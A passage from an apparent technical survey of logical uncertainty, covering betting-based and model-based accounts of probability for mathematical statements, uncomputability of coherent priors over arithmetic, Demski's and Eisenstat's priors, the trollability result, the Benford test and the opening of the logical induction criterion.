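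The stooge picks random points and tells the statistician whether each one landed in a region S, without telling her that S is the square. To her, the chance θ of landing in S is an ordinary unknown quantity. She starts with every value of θ equally likely and updates in the usual way. In the example, 10¹⁶ points give an average of 0.63661977236, and she becomes more than 99.9 percent sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge knows that θ is 2/π, which puts π between about 3.1415920 and 3.1415930, so he can report that her probability that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2 is at least 0.999.

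The statistician obeys the ordinary rules, but only because she doesn't know what S is. If she did, θ would be the constant 2/π, and the rules would forbid her to be uncertain about it. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that she needs a way to state exactly what she knows about π, so that the stooge can find a suitable substitute for it. The substitute is easy to find here, but it is hard to see what a substitute would be for Goldbach's conjecture.

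Their own proposal changes the sure-loss premise so that incoherence comes in degrees. Rounding coherent probabilities to either ten or two decimal places can make them incoherent, but it would be strange to call the two results equally irrational. They measure incoherence by dividing the gambler's guaranteed gain by an escrow, a sum that reflects the size of the bets. For mathematical ignorance, the escrow is the size of the stake. If a quantity has the constant value c and the bookie prices it at p, the rate of incoherence is |c − p|. A price of 10 cents on the true statement "the sixth digit is 2" has a rate of 0.9, and a price of 99.9 cents has a rate of 0.001. The bookie can then ask whether a more accurate price is worth the extra computation.

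A reasoner whose prices are already incoherent also needs a way to set new ones. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and the bookie sells $1 tickets on them at $0.20, $0.50 and $0.20. A gambler can buy all three for $0.90 and make a certain 10 cents. Someone then asks for a price on the third outcome against the first, with all stakes returned if the second occurs. The ordinary formula for conditional probability gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this price does not increase the bookie's rate of loss, so the formula is still useful to someone whose prices are incoherent.

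They also show that the statistician does not need the stooge. She can know that θ is 2/π and still start by spreading her belief incoherently over its possible values. If she updates on the random points by the usual formula, her beliefs almost certainly converge on 2/π and her incoherence falls to zero. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of independent observations, with coherent probabilities for each observation given any value of θ. Random points in a circle meet these conditions for π, but most open conjectures have no equivalent experiment.

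### Shalizi's two cases

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a similar obstacle without using bets. *Bayesianism in Math* (Shalizi, 2021) starts from Andrei Kolmogorov's standard 1933 definition of probability, which requires a set of possible outcomes, a collection of sets of those outcomes, and a measure that assigns a probability to each set in the collection. Shalizi argues that for mathematical statements, the outcomes would have to be something like structures that satisfy a given set of axioms.

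In his first case, the axioms prove the conjecture or its negation. The conjecture is then true in every structure that satisfies the axioms or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0 from the start and doesn't change when the reasoner finds the proof.

In his second case, the axioms leave the conjecture open. Some structures make it true and others make it false, so its probability R can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. But every theorem T has probability 1, and therefore

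P(conjecture | T) = P(conjecture and T) / P(T) = R / 1 = R.

A newly proved theorem cannot change the probability, because only something the axioms do not already imply, such as a new axiom, could change it. So in both cases, proving theorems never changes the reasoner's probabilities. Mathematicians, by contrast, often become more confident in a conjecture after someone proves a special case of it.

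Shalizi considers avoiding the problem by assigning probabilities only to easily deduced statements. A hard conjecture would then have only a lower bound, from the easy statements that imply it, and an upper bound, from those it implies. But each easy statement still has probability 0 or 1, so the bounds give no useful information about an open conjecture. Weakening Kolmogorov's rules for infinite combinations of events does not help either, because every proof is finite.

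Another of Shalizi's objections, which he regards as crippling, would apply even to a reasoner who was not omniscient. Suppose the first million even numbers after 2 satisfy Goldbach's conjecture. To work out how much this supports the conjecture, the reasoner needs the probability that they would all have satisfied it if the conjecture were false. That depends on where the first counterexample would probably be, which the rules of probability don't determine.

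Each of the main constructive programmes drops a different part of his framework. Priors over sentences keep his structures and accept his two cases for the finished assignment, but drop the assumption that the reasoner has that assignment. At any moment the reasoner has only an approximation, which may break the rules. Logical induction, like Garber's evolving probability model, drops the requirement of coherence at finite times, and it supplies some of the missing guidance through a betting market over sentences. Learned predictors change what the outcomes are, because the random event is which statement comes up rather than which mathematical world is actual. Heuristic estimates drop the requirement of total evidence and, like Good's statistician, treat a fixed quantity as if it were random.

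Shalizi thinks that anyone who discards the standard rules is no longer talking about probability as people have understood it for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* is more permissive. It calls Kolmogorov's axioms the orthodoxy but notes that several leading interpretations violate at least one of them. Shalizi's stronger complaint is about people who give up omniscience without replacing it. He makes it against the philosopher David Corfield, whose account of mathematical discovery he otherwise finds sensible.

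### Five readings of "the probability is 0.8"

Even someone who accepts one of these replies has to decide what the number measures. "The probability of φ is 0.8" could mean any of the following:

- Truth: 0.8 is the reasoner's confidence that φ is true in the intended structure, such as the standard natural numbers.
- Proof: 0.8 is the probability that someone will prove φ.
- Price: 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.
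- Frequency: 80 percent of statements like φ are true.
- Models: φ is true in 80 percent of the structures that satisfy the axioms, according to some way of weighting them.

The table applies these readings to three statements. The first is that a particular digit of π is 7. Nobody has computed that digit yet, but a computer soon will.

| Reading | Digit of π | Goldbach's conjecture | Continuum hypothesis |
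|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.1 | Depends on the reasoner's evidence | Has a value only if there is an intended structure of sets |
| Proof | 0.1 | No higher than the probability of truth | 0 from ZFC, if ZFC is consistent |
| Price | 10 cents | Depends on what happens if nobody settles it | No agreed event settles the bet |
| Frequency | 0.1 | Depends on which statements count as similar | Few or no settled cases to count |
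| Models | 0 or 1 | 1 if PA proves it, 0 if it is false, otherwise depends on the weighting | Depends on the weighting |

For the digit, only the models reading disagrees with the others. By a theorem of logic, every coherent assignment corresponds to a weighting of structures, so the standard rules support this reading, which produces Savage's puzzle. The other four readings agree only if the digit is feasible to compute. For the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, 0.1 is still a sensible probability of truth, but the probability that anyone will prove the statement is close to zero, and nobody can settle a bet on it.

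If the probability of a mathematical statement is read as the probability that it has a proof, we need to distinguish whether a proof exists from whether someone will publish one. Kurt Gödel noted in a 1956 letter that a program can always determine whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the obvious method tries all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, and that for n = 1,000 the universe would decay long before it finished. "There is a proof of at most 1,000 symbols" is therefore an unfinished calculation, like the digit of π, and raises the same puzzle. "Someone will publish a proof by 2100" is an ordinary prediction about people and machines.

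A person could reasonably give a probability of 0.95 that Goldbach's conjecture is true, 0.40 that it will be proved by 2100, and 0.01 that a counterexample will be found by then. A ticket that pays $1 for a proof by 2100, and nothing otherwise, is worth 40 cents to her. If the ticket also refunds its price when neither a proof nor a counterexample is found by then, it is worth 0.40/0.41, or about 98 cents. The refund brings the price closer to her 0.95 probability that the conjecture is true, but the price still depends on which answer would be easier to establish.

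The frequency reading has the advantage of being testable against settled cases, which is how one measures calibration. The comparison class is obvious for digits of π, but Goldbach's conjecture belongs to many classes, including famous conjectures in number theory and claims that hold for the first million numbers. The share of true statements may differ between these classes.

The readings differ most if someone proves that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA. As with any Π1 statement, such a proof would show that the conjecture is true, so the probability of truth should rise to 1. The probability of a proof in PA would fall to 0. On the models reading, the probability could be one half, because the conjecture would fail in some nonstandard models.

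Dai's agent needs the probability that a mathematical statement is true. In counterfactual mugging, the payout depends on what the prediction program returns, whether or not anyone could have proved it in advance. If the agent's module reported the probability of a proof instead, the agent would undervalue paying.

The truth reading is hardest to apply to the continuum hypothesis. Someone who believes there is one intended universe of sets can be 80 percent confident that the hypothesis is true there, even though ZFC cannot settle it. Someone who thinks several kinds of universe are equally legitimate has no such fact to be confident about. She can still predict how likely mathematicians are to adopt an axiom that settles it. She can also assign weights to the structures that satisfy ZFC, but the axioms don't supply those weights, and by Shalizi's second case no theorem of ZFC would ever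 change the resulting probability.

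## Coherent probabilities over every sentence, and why none can be computed

Logicians have studied ways of assigning weights to structures since the 1960s, and from 2012 several researchers proposed specific methods for artificial reasoners. Under all of these proposals, a program can approach a full set of coherent probabilities for arithmetic but never compute them.

### Weights on structures

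A coherent assignment gives each sentence φ of a formal language a number P(φ) that is never negative and obeys two rules:

1. If φ is provable, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If "φ and ψ are not both true" is provable, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

"Provable" can mean provable by logic alone or from axioms the reasoner accepts, so a reasoner certain of PA gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. The other familiar rules follow from these two. The probabilities of φ and not-φ add up to 1, a refutable sentence has probability 0, and if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ).

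The logician Haim Gaifman connected such assignments with structures in 1964. If a total weight of 1 is spread over the structures, and P(φ) is the weight of those in which φ is true, then P is coherent. Conversely, every coherent assignment comes from exactly one such distribution of weight. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves this for higher-order logic, which can express claims about all properties and functions as well as all objects. The proof relies on the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a collection of sentences is true in some structure, then the whole collection is true in some structure. The probabilities of single sentences therefore also determine the weights of infinite combinations of sentences.

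Coherence does not guarantee that a general claim has a sensible probability in relation to its cases. Hutter and colleagues describe a structure that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus some nonstandard objects. A property B holds of everything in it except one nonstandard object. An assignment with all its weight on this structure gives probability 1 to B(0), to B(1) and to every later case, but 0 to "everything has B". Gaifman's condition rules this out by requiring that

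P(for every n, φ(n)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)),

where the limit is taken as n grows.

Gaifman's condition matters for learning from examples. A general claim implies its cases, so its probability after n successful cases is P(the claim) divided by P(the first n cases). If the claim starts with a positive probability and the condition holds for that claim, P(the first n cases) approaches P(the claim) as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1. The ratio does not tend to 1 if either requirement fails.

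Hutter and colleagues prove that some assignment meets both requirements for every general claim that holds in at least one suitable structure. Roughly, a structure is suitable if any exception to a general claim has a name in the language. They list all the sentences that are true in some suitable structure, choose one such structure for each sentence, and give the i-th structure a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1. No program can carry out the construction, because no program can decide in general which sentences belong on the list.

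A reasoner cannot learn from examples if it takes the simpler approach of treating "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on as independent tosses of a fair coin. After a million black ravens, it still gives the next one a probability of one half of being black, and it is certain that a raven of another colour exists. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to give weight directly to general claims, even if the reasoner only wants to predict the next case.

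In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition is too strong to be useful. PA settles every claim about particular numbers that a calculation can check. If a Π1 statement is true, PA proves each of its cases, so any finite number of them together have probability 1, and the condition gives the statement probability 1 too. The same reasoning extends to Π2 statements and to longer alternations of "for every" and "there is". A reasoner that is certain of PA and satisfies the condition must therefore give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetic truths. A formula can describe the limit of a program's outputs, so no program can compute these probabilities, even in the limit.

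### Demski's random theories

A prior that a program can approach therefore has to violate Gaifman's condition somewhere. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed one in 2012. It builds a random theory one sentence at a time:

1. Draw a sentence at random by choosing its symbols one after another with fixed probabilities. Long sentences are less likely than short ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and discard it otherwise.
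3. Repeat without end.

P(φ) is the probability that the process eventually keeps φ. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. A provable sentence cannot contradict anything on the list, so the process eventually draws and keeps it. If φ is on the list, nothing that contradicts a consequence of φ can join it, so all the consequences of φ eventually join too. In the end the list contains exactly one of φ and not-φ for every φ. Each run therefore produces a complete theory, and P is coherent because it averages over these theories.

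Demski's version starts with an empty list. The designer can make the reasoner certain of PA by putting the axioms of PA on the list before the first draw. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* allows such starting axioms in a later variant, which draws random programs instead of random sentences. Demski developed this variant with Benja Fallenstein and another colleague.

The second step is difficult because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's solution is to run many trials, where trial t spends t units of time looking for a contradiction after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. A trial ends when φ or not-φ is on the list. The share of trials that end with φ approaches P(φ), since every contradiction takes a finite time to find and later trials search for longer. But nobody can say how close the share is after any given number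 of trials, because a contradiction that takes a trillion steps to find will distort all the trials whose searches are too short to reach it. Demski's prior is therefore computably approximable but not computable.

This makes an unfinished approximation somewhat like mathematical judgement. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the theorem's probability depends on how well it fits what is known, as with any other unproved statement. Demski expects the probability of a general claim to tend to rise as more of its cases turn out true, though he could not make this precise. He acknowledges that the probability need not approach 1, however many cases turn out true.

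The prior also handles statistical evidence poorly. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a problem that Paul Christiano raised at a MIRI workshop. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90 percent of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements φ(1), φ(2), ... are true. With no other information, it should give each a probability of 0.9. But Demski's process decides each statement by a fair coin toss. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ statements, half of them false, it has used up the 10 percent that can be false, so the rest must be true. Statements with short descriptions usually come up early and keep a probability of about one half, so the reasoner expects exceptions to the trend to be concentrated among them only because they are short.

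### No program can compute a coherent assignment for PA

A better prior could correct such faults, but no prior would make the probabilities computable. Suppose P is coherent and certain of PA, and some program can calculate P(φ) to any accuracy for any sentence φ. The existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction.

List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Start with "0 = 0", which has probability 1, and go through the list, adding either each sentence or its negation. Let ψ be the conjunction of everything chosen so far. By coherence,

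P(ψ and φ) + P(ψ and not-φ) = P(ψ).

At least one of the two terms on the left is P(ψ)/2 or more. A program that works with approximations may never determine which term is larger, because they could be equal. But it can find one that is more than P(ψ)/3 by calculating both more and more accurately until one is certain to be above that threshold. The search must end because one of the terms is at least P(ψ)/2. The program then adds φ or not-φ accordingly and moves on to the next sentence.

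After n steps, the conjunction of the chosen sentences has probability at least 1/3ⁿ. This is above zero, so PA does not refute the conjunction. The chosen sentences are therefore consistent with PA. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program would never choose it. They also settle every sentence, so they form a complete and consistent extension of PA whose members a program can recognise. Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem shows that no such extension exists, so P cannot be computable.

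Philosophers disagree about what this means for rationality. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that if no computable agent can meet a standard, it is not a norm for real agents, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. On this view, a reasoner who falls short of coherence with PA has done nothing wrong. Jennifer Carr defends theories of ideal rationality against this sort of objection, arguing that any line between limitations that excuse a reasoner, such as poor memory, and those that don't, such as bias, would be a matter of convention. Lopez-Wild responds by allowing for only one limitation, that the reasoner can do no more than a computer with unlimited time and memory, and asks which weaker standards such a reasoner could meet.

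### Coin tosses do not help

The argument so far applies to deterministic programs. A program that tosses coins can do some tasks that deterministic programs cannot, provided the task has many acceptable answers. For example, no deterministic program can keep printing longer and longer strings that cannot be compressed to half their length, because the program itself would serve as a short description of them. Coin tosses almost always produce such strings.

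PA has infinitely many complete and consistent extensions, so we might hope to find one by chance. Levin (2013) notes in *Forbidden Information* that this works for some theories that, like PA, have no computable completion. One can construct such a theory for which a program lists pairs of axioms, and choosing one axiom at random from each pair gives a consistent completion with 99 percent probability.

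Levin proves that PA is different. He measures the information two strings share as the number of bits saved by encoding them together instead of separately. Calculation cannot increase a string's information about a fixed target, and coin tosses add k bits of it with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ. Levin's target is a number ρ that a program can approach from below but whose binary digits have no pattern that allows a shorter description. He shows that any method of answering all yes-or-no questions of n bits consistently with PA must contain nearly n bits of information about the opening digits of ρ, and the chance that coin tosses supply this much falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿ.

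The same limit applies to probabilities. The procedure in the last proof turns any coherent assignment that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 into a completion of PA, so the assignment must contain the same unobtainable information about ρ. A randomised program has probability zero of producing such an assignment. A program can still approximate Demski's prior, as it can ρ, because an approximation may be revised forever without any bound on its remaining error.

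Gödel thought that mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms from the meaning of the concepts involved, in a way no machine could imitate, until every clear yes-or-no question had an answer. Levin wanted to rule this out. He argues that no physical process can increase the information we have about a specific mathematical sequence, in which case his theorem rules out Gödel's hope for people as well as machines. But this principle is an assumption about the physical world, and someone who believes in a special faculty of mathematical insight could reject it.

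### The price of certainty about Π1 statements

If a computable assignment is impossible, a designer might settle for one that a program can approach in the limit, and ask that the limit be as good as possible. One natural requirement is that the reasoner become certain of every true Π1 statement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the reasoner will find that every even number it checks, starting from 4, is a sum of two primes, and it seems that its confidence should tend to 1 even if no proof exists.

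MIRI's *New report* announced a theorem against this, which Will Sawin and Demski had proved at a workshop in July 2013. If a computably approximable assignment has this property and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements.

A self-referential sentence provides a short derivation. Let Pₘ(φ) be the program's estimate for φ at stage m, and let P(φ) be the limit of these estimates. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01. By the technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to

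for every n there is a stage m > n at which Pₘ(G) < ε.

For given n and m, we can check whether m > n and Pₘ(G) < ε by running the program, so G is a Π2 statement.

Suppose that G is false. Then after some stage n the estimate for G never falls below ε, so P(G) is at least ε. But "the estimate for G is at least ε at every stage after n" is then a true Π1 statement, so by assumption it has probability 1. PA proves that this statement implies not-G. By coherence, not-G has probability 1 and G has probability 0, which contradicts P(G) being at least ε. So G is true. The estimates for G therefore fall below ε infinitely often, and their limit P(G) is at most ε.

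The derivation assumes only that the program's estimates converge and that their limit gives probability 1 to every true Π1 statement and satisfies two coherence conditions. The first is that if PA proves that A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The second is that the probabilities of G and not-G add up to 1. Replacing ε with 1/n in the definition of G, and starting from n = 1, gives a slightly stronger result, in which G is a true Π2 statement with probability exactly 0.

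A reasoner that becomes certain of every true Π1 statement therefore also becomes certain that some true Π2 statement is false. Updating cannot correct this, since no evidence raises a probability of zero. The twin prime conjecture and P ≠ NP are also Π2 statements, but the theorem does not imply that the reasoner would be wrong about them. The sentence G is about the reasoner's own estimates, and the theorem leaves open how many ordinary conjectures the reasoner would also wrongly assign probability zero.

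The alternative is to remain uncertain about some true Π1 statements, as Demski's prior does. It gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, because any such sentence could be the first one drawn. If a Π1 statement is true but PA cannot prove it, as with the consistency of PA, its negation always keeps a positive probability. This means the reasoner gives some probability to nonstandard models in which the statement has a counterexample that no calculation will ever reach.

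The second choice is safer, because a reasoner that gives a true statement a probability of 0.99 will rarely make a bad decision as a result, whereas a probability of 0 could be disastrous. Hahn reports that participants in the December 2013 workshop wanted every sentence of length l to have a probability of at least 2⁻ˡ, unless coherence forces it to zero. No approximable prior can satisfy this condition and also become certain of every true Π1 statement, since G would then need a positive probability. But Demski's construction does not ensure that the remaining doubt about a true Π1 statement is small.

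### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

The results about limits leave open how a reasoner should change its probabilities before it reaches the limit. It can start with an assignment that respects only "and", "or" and "not" and treats sentences that begin "for every" as unanalysed units. A program can check this much coherence with truth tables. The reasoner then learns the theorems of PA one at a time, as someone proves them, and updates on each by the usual rule for conditional probability.

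*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that whoever chooses which theorems such a reasoner sees can manipulate its probabilities. The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, depends on the fact that no program can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into two boxes so that every theorem of PA is in the first and every refutable sentence is in the second. For any program that sorts every sentence into one of the two boxes, let R be the sentence "the program puts R in the second box". If the program puts R in the second box, PA can confirm this by calculation, so R is a theorem in the wrong box. If it puts R in the first, PA can refute R, so R is again in the wrong box.

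Let s be any sentence with probability strictly between 0 and 1, and assume that the program outputs exact fractions. If every theorem had a probability above one half given s, every refutable sentence would have a probability below one half given s, and the program could tell the two kinds apart, which no program can do. So some theorem t has a probability of at most one half given s. A troll who wants to lower the reasoner's confidence in s can search for t and then announce a proof of "s implies t", which is a theorem because t is.

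For example, suppose that s has probability 0.5 and that t has probability 0.4 given s. The reasoner's weight is divided as follows:

| Case | Before | After learning "s implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| s and not-t | 0.3 | 0 |
| not-s | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The probability of s falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Each such announcement at least halves the odds on s, so ten of them reduce even odds to 1 to 1,024 or less. The troll can then raise the probability of s again by finding theorems that are improbable given not-s, and can repeat the cycle any number of times without announcing anything false.

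Something similar can happen to people who learn of the Banach-Tarski theorem, which shows that the axiom of choice lets one divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. They may come to doubt the axiom, although the theorem is only a consequence of it that they had not noticed.

A troll can push the probability of a statement that someone will later prove, until the proof arrives, and not only that of independent statements, where beliefs might seem hardly to matter. Even without a troll, a reasoner that chooses which theorems to look for next could mislead itself by an unlucky choice. One reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested that a theorem prover could always follow a consequence of a statement s with a consequence of not-s, so that the effects roughly cancel, but it is unclear what conditions would keep the probability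 within a narrow range.

Another suggestion, made in a discussion at MIRI, was that the reasoner should consider how it came to see each proof. If someone shows you only red balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the other balls depends on whether the person chose which ones to show you at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that does something like this.

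Eisenstat starts with Demski's random list of sentences but requires consistency only in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. He then treats the list as the order in which the reasoner will learn things. When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner updates on the theorem being next on the list, not just on it being true. The sentences after it are still random draws.

Let μ(s) be the probability of drawing s in a single draw. As long as what the reasoner has learned does not settle s, the next sentence on the list is s with probability at least μ(s), and not-s with probability at least μ(not-s). The probability of s therefore stays between μ(s) and 1 − μ(not-s), whatever theorems a troll announces.

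The reasoner's probabilities also converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences it eventually learns, not their order. If it eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent and assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA. A program can calculate the probabilities at each finite stage to any accuracy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the reasoner is not yet certain of the theorems it hasn't seen.

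Eisenstat's result guarantees less than its title might suggest, because its bounds on a sentence's probability can be very loose. If the process chooses each symbol with a probability of about 1/20, a sentence of ten symbols has a μ of about 10⁻¹³. The sentence's probability can't fall below that, but a troll could still move it from one half to one in a trillion. The bounds prevent endless swings between near-certainty and near-impossibility, and convergence ensures that the swings eventually die down, but neither makes the reasoner's probabilities reasonable at any particular time.

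### Coherence over a short list of sentences

A reasoner can also avoid the impossibility proof by assigning probabilities to fewer sentences. In 2004 Gaifman proposed that the probabilities should cover only a finite set of sentences and respect only those deductions in which every step is in the set. Demski repeats Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century mathematician who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it is not. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this false belief implied that 0 = 1. But the deduction passes through sentences he had never considered, so by Gaifman's standard he was not incoherent.

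Hahn gives a precise version of this standard. Let S be a finite set of sentences that contains the negation of each of its members. If φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ" are all in S, the probability of the first must equal the sum of the probabilities of the other two. Two sentences in S must have the same probability if someone can prove them equivalent using only sentences in S. Someone wondering whether 8,051 is prime can coherently give a probability of 0.11 as long as S does not contain the steps of the calculation 83 × 97 = 8,051. If she adds those steps to S, she has to change her answer to zero.

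Hutter and colleagues show that probabilities for n sentences extend to a coherent assignment for the whole language exactly when they are a weighted average of the non-contradictory combinations of true (1) and false (0) for those sentences, as in de Finetti's theorem. There are 2ⁿ combinations in total, and no program can always determine which are contradictory. A reasoner with limited resources can exclude only the ones it has so far found contradictory, much as Hacking proposed.

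Such a rule still permits many different probabilities, so the reasoner needs a way to choose among them. In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, Steiner suggests deducing as much as time allows and then choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the combinations of true and false that remain. His example is a robot that has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime. At first it gives every possible answer, including 2, a probability of one half, because it has not yet worked out that only one answer can be right. The ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false. When the robot proves that at least one answer is correct, it removes the combination in which all ten are false and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023.

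The probabilities can take an indirect route to a sensible value. Suppose that exactly one of three statements A, B and C is true, and that the robot discovers this in four steps:

| What the robot has just proved | Combinations left | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
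| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

If A is the true statement, two of these correct deductions lower its probability. The last one raises it without mentioning A, so the robot has to keep track of every statement proved to be connected to A, even indirectly.

Steiner's method always produces an answer, and if the robot has enough time to find a proof, the answer is correct. But the probabilities depend on which sentences are on the list, and evidence short of proof has little effect on them. Suppose the list contains a Π1 statement U and ten of its cases, and the robot has proved only that U implies each case. U is true in one possible combination of truth values and false in 1,024, so its probability is 1/1,025. If the list contained none of the cases, the probability would be one half. Once the robot has checked all ten cases and found them true, two combinations remain, and the probability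 of U returns to one half.

If the robot adds an eleventh case that it has not checked, three combinations remain. The new case is true in two of them, so the robot gives it a probability of 2/3. It would give the same probability after a million successful checks, because each check removes combinations without making the next case more likely. Mathematicians would be far more confident by then. To match them, a reasoner needs to learn from how often similar statements have turned out to be true, and coherence over a short list does not give it a way to do so.

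## Logical induction

To learn from similar statements, a reasoner must be able to tell which ones are similar. Its probabilities should also respect the logical connections between statements. Two proposals from 2015 and 2016 each dealt with one of these problems. Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI published later in 2016, deals with both by running a market in which programs bet on mathematical sentences.

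### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test for methods that assign probabilities quickly. It uses a rapidly growing sequence that starts with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and nobody is likely to ever learn its first digit. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. Under this law, the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for the digit 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Someone with no time to calculate should therefore give "the first digit is 1" a probability of about 0.301. A method passes the Benford test if it keeps to a set time limit and the probabilities it gives these sentences approach log₁₀ 2 as the sequence continues.

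A programmer could pass this test by writing 0.301 into the code. The generalised test therefore covers every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. Each sentence in such a sequence must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise the members of the sequence quickly. In addition, no quick program may pick out members that are true noticeably more or less often than the rest. If a program k bits long picks out m sentences, the share of them that are provable may differ from the coin's bias p by less than

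c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. Real coin tosses would stay within this limit, for some c, with probability 1. Nobody has proved that the first digits in the original test are this unpredictable, so Garrabrant and colleagues assume it.

The algorithm has to decide which comparison class to use for a sentence. It tests a range of candidate probabilities against simple classes that contain the sentence. A candidate does well if, for every such class Y, there is another simple class X for which the candidate is close to the share of provable sentences among the sentences in both X and Y. The algorithm chooses the candidate with the best worst-case result, and this method passes the generalised test.

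The algorithm does nothing to make the probabilities of related sentences consistent. If a sentence is independent of the axioms, it is unclear whether the algorithm's probabilities for it and its double negations converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any method could pass their test and also approach a coherent assignment.

### Inductive coherence

An assignment that is coherent only in the limit can give a theorem any probability at all until someone finds the proof. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, looked for a condition that takes effect sooner. Let Pₙ(φ) be a program's estimate for φ at stage n. Call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... quick if a program can write out φₙ in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. The estimates are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

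1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. Pₙ(φₙ) converges for every quick sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next.
3. Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 for any three quick sequences such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

These conditions apply to the nth sentence at stage n, however long its proof is. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φₙ whose shortest proofs grow enormously. Taking each ψₙ and χₙ to be a contradiction, condition 3 implies that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. The estimates therefore become accurate about as fast as the program writes the theorems down, long before anyone could prove them. The conditions also apply to sequences that repeat a single sentence forever, which shows that the limit is coherent.

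The variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs meets all three conditions. But inductive coherence does not require sensible frequencies. Like Hacking's rules, it lets a reasoner favour one value of a remote digit of π for no reason. The paper acknowledges this gap and leaves open how to combine its approach with the Benford test.

### The criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a single condition about betting instead of a list of conditions, though its exact definition has several parts. Unlike de Finetti's gambler, the gambler here is a program that must find its bets efficiently and be able to win without limit.

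A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n, with each set containing all the earlier ones. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day, and this price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the day's price.

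A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. For example, if φ is cheaper than not-not-φ by d, a trader could buy d shares of φ and sell d shares of not-not-φ. A trader is efficiently computable if it writes out its strategy for day n in time bounded by a fixed power of n.

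The function from prices to orders must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never makes the order jump. Without this rule, a trader could profit from some sentences whatever their price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought χ at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit. If a continuous trader buys at some prices and sells at others, its order must pass through zero in between, so there is a price at which it doesn't trade.

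A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Like Hacking's personally possible worlds, plausible worlds can contain mathematical falsehoods that nobody has yet ruled out.

The last part is exploitation. On each day n, every plausible world W gives a value to everything the trader has bought and sold so far, including the cash it has paid and received:

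W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ),

where Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, it risks a limited amount and can gain without limit.

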